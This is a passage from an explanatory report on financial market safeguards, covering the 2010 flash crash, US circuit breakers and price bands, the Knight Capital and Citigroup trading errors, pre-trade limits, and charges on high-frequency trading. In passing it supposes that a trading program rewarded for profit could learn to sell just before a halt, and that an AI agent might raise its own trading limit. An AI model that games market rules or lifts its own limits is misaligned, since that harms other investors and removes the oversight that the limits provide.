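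The best-known rival explanation is that illegal trading contributed to the crash. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing the E-mini market. On the day of the crash, his program placed large orders to sell slightly above the best price and kept moving them so that they would not trade. At times they made up more than a fifth of the visible orders to sell. The authorities said he had contributed to the imbalance behind the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

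Sarao probably did not cause the crash. His program withdrew its large orders by about 2:40, before the steepest fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. Economists who later re-examined the market data judged it very unlikely that he caused the crash or could have foreseen it. In their simulation, a large sale in an already thin market was enough to produce a flash crash. They also found unexplained faults in the market's data feeds very close to the times when the fall and the recovery began. Even if they are right, his spoofing was illegal and could have harmed other traders. The regulators' 2010 report does not mention him, which shows how hard it can be to detect misconduct even with full trading records.

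### Circuit breakers for the whole market

The US already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but the flash crash did not trigger them. Exchanges had adopted these trading halts in 1988, after the 1987 crash. In October 1997 they closed the market early after a fall of only about 7%, so exchanges raised the thresholds to falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow. On 6 May 2010 the Dow was down about 9% at its lowest, short of the lowest threshold. The stock exchange IEX wrote in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) that most people afterwards thought a halt would have been better. Exchanges then lowered the thresholds and replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, which covers more companies.

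Under the current rule, trading in shares and share options halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day. If the index closed at 5,000, the next day's thresholds would be 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. In the flash crash the S&P 500 was down more than 8% at its low, so today's rule would have halted trading.

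### Price bands for single shares

The rule most closely connected to the flash crash is the limit up-limit down (LULD) plan, which the SEC approved as a trial in 2012 and made permanent in 2019. It sets a band around each share's recent price and forbids trades outside it. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains the method.

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, and it changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%. The band extends 5% above and below this price for main-index shares trading above $3, and 10% for most other shares above $3. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the bands for index shares double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

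An index share with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell drops to $23.75, buyers have 15 seconds to take it. If nobody does and the seller doesn't cancel, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. While they apply, these price bands prevent sales at one cent like those in 2010.

Because the band follows the price, it stops sudden jumps but not steady falls. If a share falls 1% a minute and trades evenly, its five-minute average is only about 2.5% above the current price. Even with the delay in updating the reference price, the share can stay inside a 5% band and lose about 26% in half an hour without a pause. The market-wide halt would take effect if most of the market fell at that rate, but not if a single share did.

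Trading pauses are now routine. There were 10,763 in 2025, about 43 per trading day and 22% more than in 2024. About 65% were in shares that cost $3 or more and were outside the main indices. Prices touched a band more than 97,000 times, but trading continued without a pause in about eight out of nine cases.

The price bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., and US exchanges are extending their hours. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca plan to start trading overnight on 6 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) reports that overnight trading on other venues made up only about 0.9% of US share volume when SEC staff measured it, but had grown by 359% in a year.

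For the new overnight session, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary bands that generally allow moves of 20% from two prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m. If these are $50 and $52, the share can trade overnight between $40 and $62.40. The bands stay fixed all night. Reaching one does not trigger an automatic pause, but the exchange that lists the share can halt trading in it until morning. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges accept that fixed bands may keep prices from adjusting to news, but argue that protection from mistaken trades in a thin market matters more. An AI agent that trades while its owner sleeps faces much looser bands than it would during the day.

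### The record in August 2015 and March 2020

The daytime bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015. Prices had fallen sharply in China, US futures reached their overnight limit, and many US shares opened late. The S&P 500 fell about 5% at its lowest, too little to trigger a market-wide halt, but the SEC counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded products.

About a fifth of exchange-traded products fell by 20% or more that morning, a far higher proportion than among the shares in the index. An exchange-traded fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because arbitrageurs buy the fund when it is cheap and sell the shares it holds. When those shares had not opened or were paused, arbitrageurs could neither work out what the fund was worth nor sell the shares. Pauses that protected investors in a share therefore also made the funds holding it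 harder to price.

The way the bands were set caused part of the trouble. If a share opened without a trade, its first reference price was the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, which can be far apart at the start of a bad day. Exchanges later switched to using the previous day's closing price in such cases.

The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) reviews those days, drawing on the work of exchanges, the brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA and advisers from large trading firms.

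| Date in March 2020 | When the S&P 500 had fallen 7% | Change by the close |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| Monday 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| Wednesday 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The group concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without doing harm. The index did not fall 13% on any of the four days. But the group's members run the halts or trade under them, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt. The news was also bad enough to justify large falls, so the halts could at most make them more orderly.

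Independent evidence is mixed but tends to support the same conclusion. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile and spreads wider just after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest.

The halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened, before most S&P 500 shares had completed their opening auctions. The group considered banning halts so soon after the opening but decided against it. In October 2020, CME Group changed its rules for futures, as an earlier task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms had recommended. After a 7% or 13% fall, share-index futures now reopen five minutes before shares do, which gives investors a current price. The lack of reliable prices had been one of the main problems in 1987.

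### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

Critics of circuit breakers argue that investors who expect a halt will rush to sell before it. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems drawn to the threshold.

Suppose trading halts if the price falls to 93, the price is now 93.5, and an investor has to raise cash today. The investor expects to sell later at 94 if trading continues, but at only 92 when the market reopens after a halt. Waiting gives a higher expected price than selling now only if the chance of a halt is below 25%. Above that, the investor sells at once, which pushes the price closer to 93 and makes a halt more likely, so others sell too. Without the halt rule, the same investor might have waited. Buyers also have a reason to hold back if they expect lower prices after the halt.

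The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that the results are better for circuit breakers in models that allow for traders who know different things, and cites 1991 work by Greenwald and Stein. When prices fall fast, buyers cannot be sure what price their orders will get, so some stay away. A halt lets them see other orders before they commit money, which may be how the five-second pause helped in 2010.

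The most striking evidence for the magnet effect comes from China. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index fell 5%, trading stopped, and the fall reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the first halt came within 15 minutes of the opening, and the fall reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that night and said that it had a magnet effect.

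A weakening currency also contributed to the falls, as did the expectation that large shareholders would sell when a temporary ban on their sales ended. But the speed of the second fall on each day fits the theory well. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and anyone who had not sold before the market reached the second had to wait until the next trading day. Buyers had another reason to wait, because they could not sell shares on the day they bought them.

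Defenders of halts reply that China's failure came from its design. The US thresholds of 7% and 13% are six points apart, and a seller who doesn't sell before a halt waits 15 minutes. The MIT centre observed that prices did appear to fall faster as they neared 7% in March 2020. It also quoted the New York Stock Exchange's finding that on three of the four days with halts, the market then stayed near that level for most of the day. The WFE, the trade body of the world's exchanges, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, the opposite of what the theory predicts, and that selling pressure eased after trading resumed.

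A panic can speed up even when no halt is likely, so faster falls near a threshold don't prove a magnet effect. March 2020 is also a limited test, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening. That left little time for a rush to build up, although futures had already reached their limit overnight and traders could expect trouble. The market approached the threshold slowly only on 18 March, when it took about two hours.

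On balance, trading halts do not always make panics worse, but they are risky when their thresholds are close together or they shut the market for a long time. A brief pause with a trigger that traders cannot easily predict gives them less reason to rush to trade before it. The 2010 pause was of this kind because its trigger depended partly on stop orders that other traders could not see. The design of halts matters more if machines learn to trade, because a program rewarded for profit could learn, without being told, that selling just before a halt is profitable. A separate stop for AI trading, an idea the Bank of England has raised, could create the same incentive.

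## Knight Capital's faulty software in 2012 and limits on trusted systems

Pre-trade limits can work inside a single firm, unlike trading halts and price bands. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US broker and market maker, sent unintended orders for about 45 minutes. No limit stopped it, and the firm lost more than $460 million as a result. Knight was an established firm that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, and other brokers sent it their customers' orders, so the case is a good test of the claim that a trusted system needs no limits.

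### The old code on the eighth server

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to SMARS, a program that took "parent" orders from Knight's other systems, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

SMARS once used a function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter of shares traded showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to a different part of SMARS. This left Power Peg with no way to stop, but Knight did not test it again.

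In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new program for small investors' orders. Knight wrote code to take part and reused an old switch, a yes-or-no setting that had once activated an older function called Power Peg. Setting the switch to "yes" would start the new function on servers with the new code, but would still start Power Peg on any server with the old code. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a colleague to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

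The exchange's program started on 1 August. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. If a customer ordered 500 shares, that server bought 500 and then kept buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

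Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from. While looking for the fault, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

The faulty code made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing only 212 customer orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading volume, so some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

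### What the Market Access Rule requires

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks, which was called "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

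The rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market. A broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and block any order that would exceed either. It must also block orders that look like mistakes, such as those with a price or size far out of line or those that seem to repeat earlier orders. This should catch a typing error that turns an order for 2,000 shares at $2 into one for 2 shares at $2,000. Other checks block orders that break trading rules, such as those sent during a halt, and keep unauthorised people off the system.

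The limits count orders sent as well as trades completed, since a fast program can commit a broker to huge purchases within seconds. Suppose a customer has a credit limit of $1 million, has bought $300,000 of shares and has orders to buy another $600,000 waiting in the order book. The customer can send orders for only $100,000 more. Some commenters warned the SEC that counting every order in full would reduce liquidity, because market makers cancel most of their quotes. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount waiting orders, using a sound model of how many will trade. If the model predicts that 10% of this customer's waiting orders will trade, they count as $60,000, which leaves room for $640,000 in new orders.

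The broker must control the limits itself. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), only the broker that provides access to the market may adjust the financial limits during the day. It may use tools from an exchange or another supplier that is independent of the customer, but must check that they work. It must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

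The rule sets no dollar amounts, so each broker chooses its own limits and should be ready to explain them. EU law also requires trading firms to have similar controls.

Because the US rule covers all orders, whether a person or a computer creates them, it should apply to orders from AI agents. But it does not cover futures, so it would not have applied to the sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts in 2010. Its credit limits protect the broker rather than the customer. A customer who pays in cash could lose everything through bad trades without reaching a credit limit, so a cap on what a retail agent may spend is a separate safeguard.

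### The checks Knight lacked

Knight ran most of its checks before orders reached SMARS and applied few to the orders that SMARS sent out. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. This comparison would reveal an error if, for example, a parent order for 500 shares had produced child orders for 50,000. Knight's price limit did not apply to orders that, like these 212, arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

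Knight's systems put trades that they could not match to a customer's order into a separate account with a position limit of $2 million, but exceeding the limit did not block any orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect almost at once. Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Some of the firm's other strategies shut down automatically when their losses grew too large, so Knight knew how to build such a control.

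Knight also had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to find the cause of the fault while SMARS kept trading. A kill switch is of little use if staff think they must understand a fault before shutting the system down.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. When it reviewed its compliance with the new rule, it mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS failed.

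Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so Knight already had a much stronger reason than a fine to prevent such a failure, which shows that a firm can overlook a risk even when it has a strong incentive to control it.

Brokers still make some of the same mistakes. FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), written for firms to use in 2026, describes brokers that set limits unreasonable for their type of business or cannot justify their limits. Some change limits during the day without proper approval, or fail to restore them after a temporary increase. Others leave some types of order out of their price checks, or check each trading route separately and miss a customer's total activity. Some rely on a supplier's controls without understanding them, or let an exchange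 set the limits. FINRA gives no figures for how common these failings are.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, a trade that offsets the risk of another. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for their value. One unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

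The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the regulator of conduct in UK financial markets, explains why the trader didn't notice the mistake. A data feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 for each unit. The box that the trader checked showed −58 million, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most came from soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them all at once. Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, stopped some of the largest orders. A second pop-up showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

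| What happened to the basket | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

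The hard blocks and suspensions stopped about 93% of the basket by value. The trading program also spread its sales over the day, which gave the trader time to find the mistake and cancel the order about 14 minutes after the warnings appeared. Even so, Citigroup sold about 24 times as much as the trader intended and lost $48 million. An index of European shares excluding the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

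A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 had set it at $4 billion. The London desk added the same limit 11 days after the error. The limit did not need to be precise, because $4 billion is almost 70 times the intended sale but less than 1% of the mistaken one.

Human monitoring was much less effective. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave. The team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders, and some of its staff checked news services to find out why the market was falling. Another team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent its first warning by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

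The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of large financial firms, fined it another £33.9 million. According to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018, according to its *Final Notice* (2024). On another system, traders had changed a size limit about 985 times in 14 months without the approval that Citigroup's own policy required.

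### Whether trust can replace limits

Trust in a trading system's design, in the version installed and in its behaviour under unusual conditions depends on different evidence in each case. This complicates the argument for removing limits once a system has earned enough trust. The argument is that limits exist to stop bad orders, which a trusted system rarely sends, and that every limit has some drawback.

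Trusting the design means believing that the program works if it runs as written. Knight's new code did work on the seven servers that had it. Trusting the installed version means believing that the program running is the one people tested, with the right settings and connections. Knight could have tested its new code perfectly and still had the old code on the eighth server.

Citigroup had a similar problem in 2021. It switched off a check that seemed to duplicate another, and a software bug switched off several more. Months later, a single client order generated more than a million child orders, at about 600 a second, before Citigroup cancelled it. The exchange noticed the problem first. Citigroup's monitoring teams received no alert because one of the disabled checks would have sent it. An AI agent's installed version includes its language model, its instructions and the software it can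 use, and changing any of these can make earlier tests less relevant.

Even the right version of a well-designed program can cause harm in unusual conditions. On 2 May 2022, Citigroup's trading program split up the orders it received and sold the shares gradually, as it was built to do. But the orders were wrong, a data feed was missing and the usual monitoring team was away.

A pre-trade cap on a basket's value works the same way whether the cause is a typing error, old code or fraud, so a firm does not need to predict which will occur. However, the cap should not rely on the same parts as the system it restrains. Power Peg's counter was in effect a limit inside the program, and it stopped working when Knight moved it. Citigroup had a soft block on the total value of a basket, but the block needed the missing market data and could show only that no value was available. FINRA recommends having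 substitute data ready, such as the previous day's closing price.

A generous limit also places little burden on a firm while its system works. If a program normally holds up to $50 million of shares, a limit of $200 million blocks no trades on an ordinary day. The firm only has to maintain the check and accept the slight delay it causes. The SEC expected its rule to add little cost for brokers that already managed their risks prudently.

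The value of a limit can be compared with its cost. Let p be the chance of a serious failure on any one day, L the loss without a limit, M the smaller loss with one, and c the limit's average daily cost. The limit is worth having if:

p × (L − M) > c

Suppose a failure like Knight's would cost $460 million without a limit and $10 million with one. If it happens once in 5,000 trading days, or about 20 years, the limit is worth up to $90,000 a day. If the system is ten times as reliable, the limit is still worth up to $9,000 a day. A firm with a more trusted system can therefore justify spending less on limits, but it can rarely justify having none. This calculation leaves out losses to other investors. A firm has less reason to consider those losses when it sets its own limits, which is a good argument for making some limits compulsory.

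### When a limit blocks a hedge

The strongest objection is that limits suited to calm markets are most likely to block trades in turbulent ones, when hedging matters most. Suppose a market maker has sold contracts that will cost it money if shares rise, and needs to buy $100 million of shares as a hedge. It reaches its limit after buying $60 million. If prices rise 5% before anyone raises the limit, it loses $2 million on the remaining $40 million. If limits stop many firms at once, the market also loses buyers, as it did when market makers' systems paused in May 2010.

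The PRA describes two smaller examples at Citigroup. In November 2020, a software update mistakenly applied a price limit meant for clients' orders to the firm's own trades. This slowed the hedge for a $12.5 million basket of shares that Citigroup had bought from a client, until staff found and removed the limit. The loss was minor.

In May 2018, Citigroup needed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to transfer a client's position. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two and got the first part, 2 million shares, through in time, but they didn't notice that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

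These losses are tiny compared with Knight's $460 million or even Citigroup's own $48 million in 2022. But neither of these small losses occurred in a crisis, so they are not evidence of how much a blocked hedge might cost in one.

Citigroup faced that problem in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. One of its controls suspended trading in a share once the price had moved 5% since the order arrived. As markets became more volatile, Citigroup raised the threshold to 15%. The increase was reasonable, but nobody reviewed the new threshold for more than two years. In the 2022 error, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

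Allowing temporary exceptions is safer than exempting a system permanently. FINRA recommends that firms have a process for approving and recording temporary increases in credit limits, and for restoring the original limits afterward. The person who approves an increase should be able to see what the order is for and act quickly enough for a hedge to go ahead. An AI agent could request an increase but should not be able to approve its own request, because the same error that led to a bad order could then raise the limit meant to stop it.

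Firms could also let through orders that reduce risk and block only those that add to it. This works only if the control covers all the related positions. Citigroup's monitoring system did not link the matching purchase and sale in 2018, and Knight's unwanted trades appeared in an account that mixed positions from several sources. A kill switch leaves the firm with the positions it has already taken. Knight still had about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions when SMARS stopped, so a firm that uses a kill switch also needs a separate, working way to trade out of those positions.

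## Fees, taxes and delays imposed on high-frequency traders

Knight Capital and Citigroup lost money because their systems sent unintended orders. High-frequency traders can also impose costs on other investors even when their programs work correctly. Regulators and exchanges in several countries have charged fast traders for their orders or delayed those orders. Some of these charges made trading more expensive for ordinary investors.

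### How automation changed the cost of trading

Some of the best evidence that machines help investors comes from the New York Stock Exchange. Before 2003, market makers called specialists published each share's best prices by hand. The exchange then introduced a system that published new prices automatically whenever the order book changed. Trading programs got quicker feedback and sent more orders.

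The exchange moved shares to the new system gradually, so *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) could separate the system's effect from other changes in the market. A simple correlation would not show cause, since programs may trade more in shares that are already cheap to trade. The new system narrowed spreads and reduced market makers' losses to better-informed traders, particularly for large companies' shares.

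Later gains in speed may have improved markets less than the programs of 2003 did. Most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. In a dissertation on exchange delays, Zhu (2022) examined several occasions when exchanges in the New York group made their systems faster and found no improvement in market quality.

Large investors may even have lost out from high-frequency trading. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2018) examines about 1.2 million large trades in Canadian shares. When a fund buys heavily, high-frequency market makers sell to it at first, then buy shares back to restore their own holdings, competing with the fund while it is still buying. They typically reversed 32% of a position within 15 minutes while a large order was under way, but only 22% at other times. The study associates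 high-frequency trading with lower costs for small trades and higher costs for large trades by well-informed investors. If fast traders can detect such an investor's buying and profit from it, the investor has less reason to research companies.

### Races to trade at outdated prices

Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares of an index fund at £10.01. The index future jumps, and everyone can see that the fund is now worth £10.03. The market maker sends a cancellation, while several fast traders send orders to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buy order arrives before the cancellation, the buyer gains £20 at the market maker's expense. To earn that back, the market maker needs two ordinary sales of this size at a penny above the fund's value. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and it resembles the quote sniping that Kirilenko and colleagues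 found in the futures market in 2010.

The traders in this race all have the same information. Even if they all react at the same moment with the same equipment, the exchange has to process one message first, so one of them profits. Market makers quote wider spreads to cover their losses, and fast traders spend money to become slightly faster.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this spending as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms equally split race profits of £10 million a year, and a faster connection costs £2 million. If only one firm buys it, it wins every race and keeps £8 million, while the other gets nothing. If both buy it, they split the profits as before but keep only £3 million each. Both would be better off if neither bought it, but each earns more by buying, whatever the other does.

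Researchers long struggled to measure these races because ordinary order-book data doesn't record failed attempts to trade or cancel. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages in the shares of 350 companies. It counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on the same offer, or some tried to trade on it while others tried to cancel it, at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

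The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth about £2. In about a fifth of races, the price moved against the winner within a second.

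These profits equalled 0.0053% of the value of all trading outside the races, or about £5.30 on a £100,000 trade. The average cost of trading immediately, measured by the effective spread, was just over £30 on a trade of that size, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut this cost by 17%. A household that invests a few thousand pounds a year would barely notice the saving, while a fund that trades £1 billion a year would save about £53,000.

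The study's worldwide estimate of about $5 billion a year for shares alone is less certain, because it assumes that other exchanges resemble London's. Different definitions of a race also give totals from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Budish helped develop the auctions that the study recommends as a remedy, but the message records are unusually direct evidence that the races exist.

Evidence from other markets is less direct. Orders in Chicago futures often arrive within millionths of a second of each other. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) treats races as the leading explanation, but the public data leave out the failed attempts that would confirm it. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) finds an average of 68 opportunities for latency arbitrage per share per day in 120 US shares between 2010 and 2023. That figure counts outdated prices rather than actual races,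 so it isn't comparable with London's 537.

High-frequency traders can profit from almost every trade at an outdated price and still make little money overall. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites research on dark pools, private venues that hide waiting orders, in which high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96 to 99% of trades at outdated prices. An earlier estimate put the potential profit from such prices in UK dark pools at about £4.2 million a year.

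### Canada's charge for each message

IIROC, then Canada's market regulator, recovered its costs from brokers and exchanges. Until April 2012 it based its charges on trading volume. It then began to charge for trades and for messages, which include every order, change and cancellation. The rate for April was about C$0.00022 per message. Traders in the busiest group each sent an average of 250,000 messages a day, which would have cost about C$55.

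Even a charge this small could have changed traders' behaviour, because IIROC divided its costs according to each month's activity and traders did not know the rate in advance. A firm that kept quoting while others withdrew could have faced a much larger bill.

*Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) compares trading in 248 Canadian shares in the months before and after the change. It classes 94 of 3,516 trader accounts as message-intensive. These accounts sent about 82% of all messages and did 74% of their trading through limit orders that waited in the book, so many of them probably belonged to market makers.

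| Average in the 248 shares | March 2012 | April 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per day, all shares together | 20.0 million | 14.6 million |
| Message-intensive traders' share of messages | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| Value traded per share per day | C$19.3 million | C$14.7 million |
| Half the quoted spread, on a C$100,000 trade | C$64 | C$70 |
| Institutions' cost of trading immediately, on C$100,000 | C$57 | C$62 |
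| Retail investors' cost of trading immediately, on C$100,000 | C$70 | C$73 |
| Retail investors' loss on limit orders by the day's close, on C$100,000 | C$16 | C$52 |

The charge applied to the whole market at once, leaving no uncharged Canadian shares for comparison. Malinova and colleagues used a US index to account for market volatility, and saw no similar drop in US message traffic. But the value of trading in these shares fell by almost a quarter from March to April, so part of the fall in messages may reflect a quieter month. The drop in the message-intensive traders' share is better evidence that the charge had an effect.

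Spreads rose by about 9%, as expected if market makers revised their offers less often and lost more on outdated ones. In the 2013 draft, the rise in retail investors' costs was too small to distinguish from chance. According to Korajczyk and Murphy, a revised version found a clear increase of about C$9 on a C$100,000 trade.

Korajczyk and Murphy found that the same charge made smaller institutional trades more expensive and larger ones cheaper. The part of an institution's cost that does not depend on trade size rose by about 0.03%, while the price impact of its trading fell by about 15%. The two effects cancelled out for a trade of about C$2 million, where wider spreads added roughly C$600 to the cost and the smaller price impact reduced it by the same amount. The investors with the best past results gained most, with a 28% fall in price impact.

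The charge therefore shifted costs between investors as well as reducing message traffic. Because institutions manage money for small savers, someone who pays more to buy shares directly may gain a little through a pension fund.

### Italy's charge and tax

In April 2012, at the regulator's request, the Milan exchange began to charge firms that sent more than 100 orders for every trade they made. Each excess order cost between €0.01 and €0.025, until the firm's charges for the day reached €1,000. A firm that made 1,000 trades and sent 150,000 orders would have paid €500 at the lowest rate.

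In March 2013, Italy began taxing trades in the shares of Italian companies worth more than €500 million. The rate that year was 0.12% on exchanges and similar venues, and 0.22% elsewhere. The tax applied to each trader's net purchases or sales of a share over the day, so it largely missed high-frequency traders, who usually end the day holding almost nothing.

Italy therefore added a separate 0.02% tax on high-frequency orders. It applied to orders that a trader changed or cancelled within half a second, once the trader's changes and cancellations exceeded 60% of orders entered and changed that day. Cancelling a taxable €10,000 order cost €2, thousands of times Canada's charge for a message. Markets Media's *Volumes Predicted to Plummet as FTT Takes Hold in Europe* reported that market makers were exempt.

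Researchers disagree about the effect of the 2012 charge. Friederich and Payne (2014), in *Order-to-Trade Ratios and Market Liquidity*, compared Italian shares with a sample from across Europe. Spreads did not change, but the number of shares on offer in the most heavily traded stocks fell sharply, and trades moved prices more. If the best offer is still $20.01 but covers 100 shares instead of 500, someone buying 100 shares pays the same as before, but someone buying 500 pays more.

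*Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) compared 100 Italian shares with 120 German ones over three years and found that neither the charge nor the tax had a meaningful effect on liquidity overall. Trading in large companies fell in the first two months after the 2012 charge, but the effect disappeared over a longer period. The study used daily data, which don't record how many shares were on offer at each price or how many orders traders cancelled, so it is a weak test of the collapse that Friederich and Payne describe.

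The choice of comparison group also affects the results for the 2013 tax. Spreads on large Italian companies narrowed slightly relative to German shares when the tax began. But Capelle-Blancard compared medium-sized Italian companies with smaller, exempt ones and found that the medium-sized companies' spreads widened by about 0.075 percentage points when the tax began and by another 0.09 when Italy extended it to derivatives. These increases are large relative to the medium-sized group's average spread of 0.39%. Galvani and Ackman (2021), in *Financial Transaction Tax, Liquidity, and Informational Efficiency*, also found that spreads widened more for medium-sized companies than for large ones.

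The tax most clearly affected where people traded. Total trading in Italian shares fell from about €1,000 billion in the year before the tax to about €800 billion in the year after. The tax rate was higher for trades made away from exchanges and similar venues, and these trades accounted for all of the net decline. They fell to about a fifth of their earlier level, while trading on the exchanges grew.

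It is hard to tell how much of this came from the separate tax on high-frequency orders, because it took effect at the same time as the main tax. Coelho (2014) found in *Dodging Robin Hood*, a study of the French and Italian taxes, that high-frequency trading responded far more strongly than anything else. France's tax on cancelled orders raised no money in 2012, according to a government estimate cited in *The Impact of the French Financial Transaction Tax on HFT Activities*. That could mean the tax discouraged cancelled orders, as intended, or that traders found a way around it or qualified for an exemption.

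### Speed bumps

The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, which is too short for a person to notice but at least 35 times the usual winning margin in the London races. IEX receives price changes from other exchanges without this delay. When the best prices elsewhere rise by two cents, it can update orders that customers have tied to the market price before a fast trader's order gets through.

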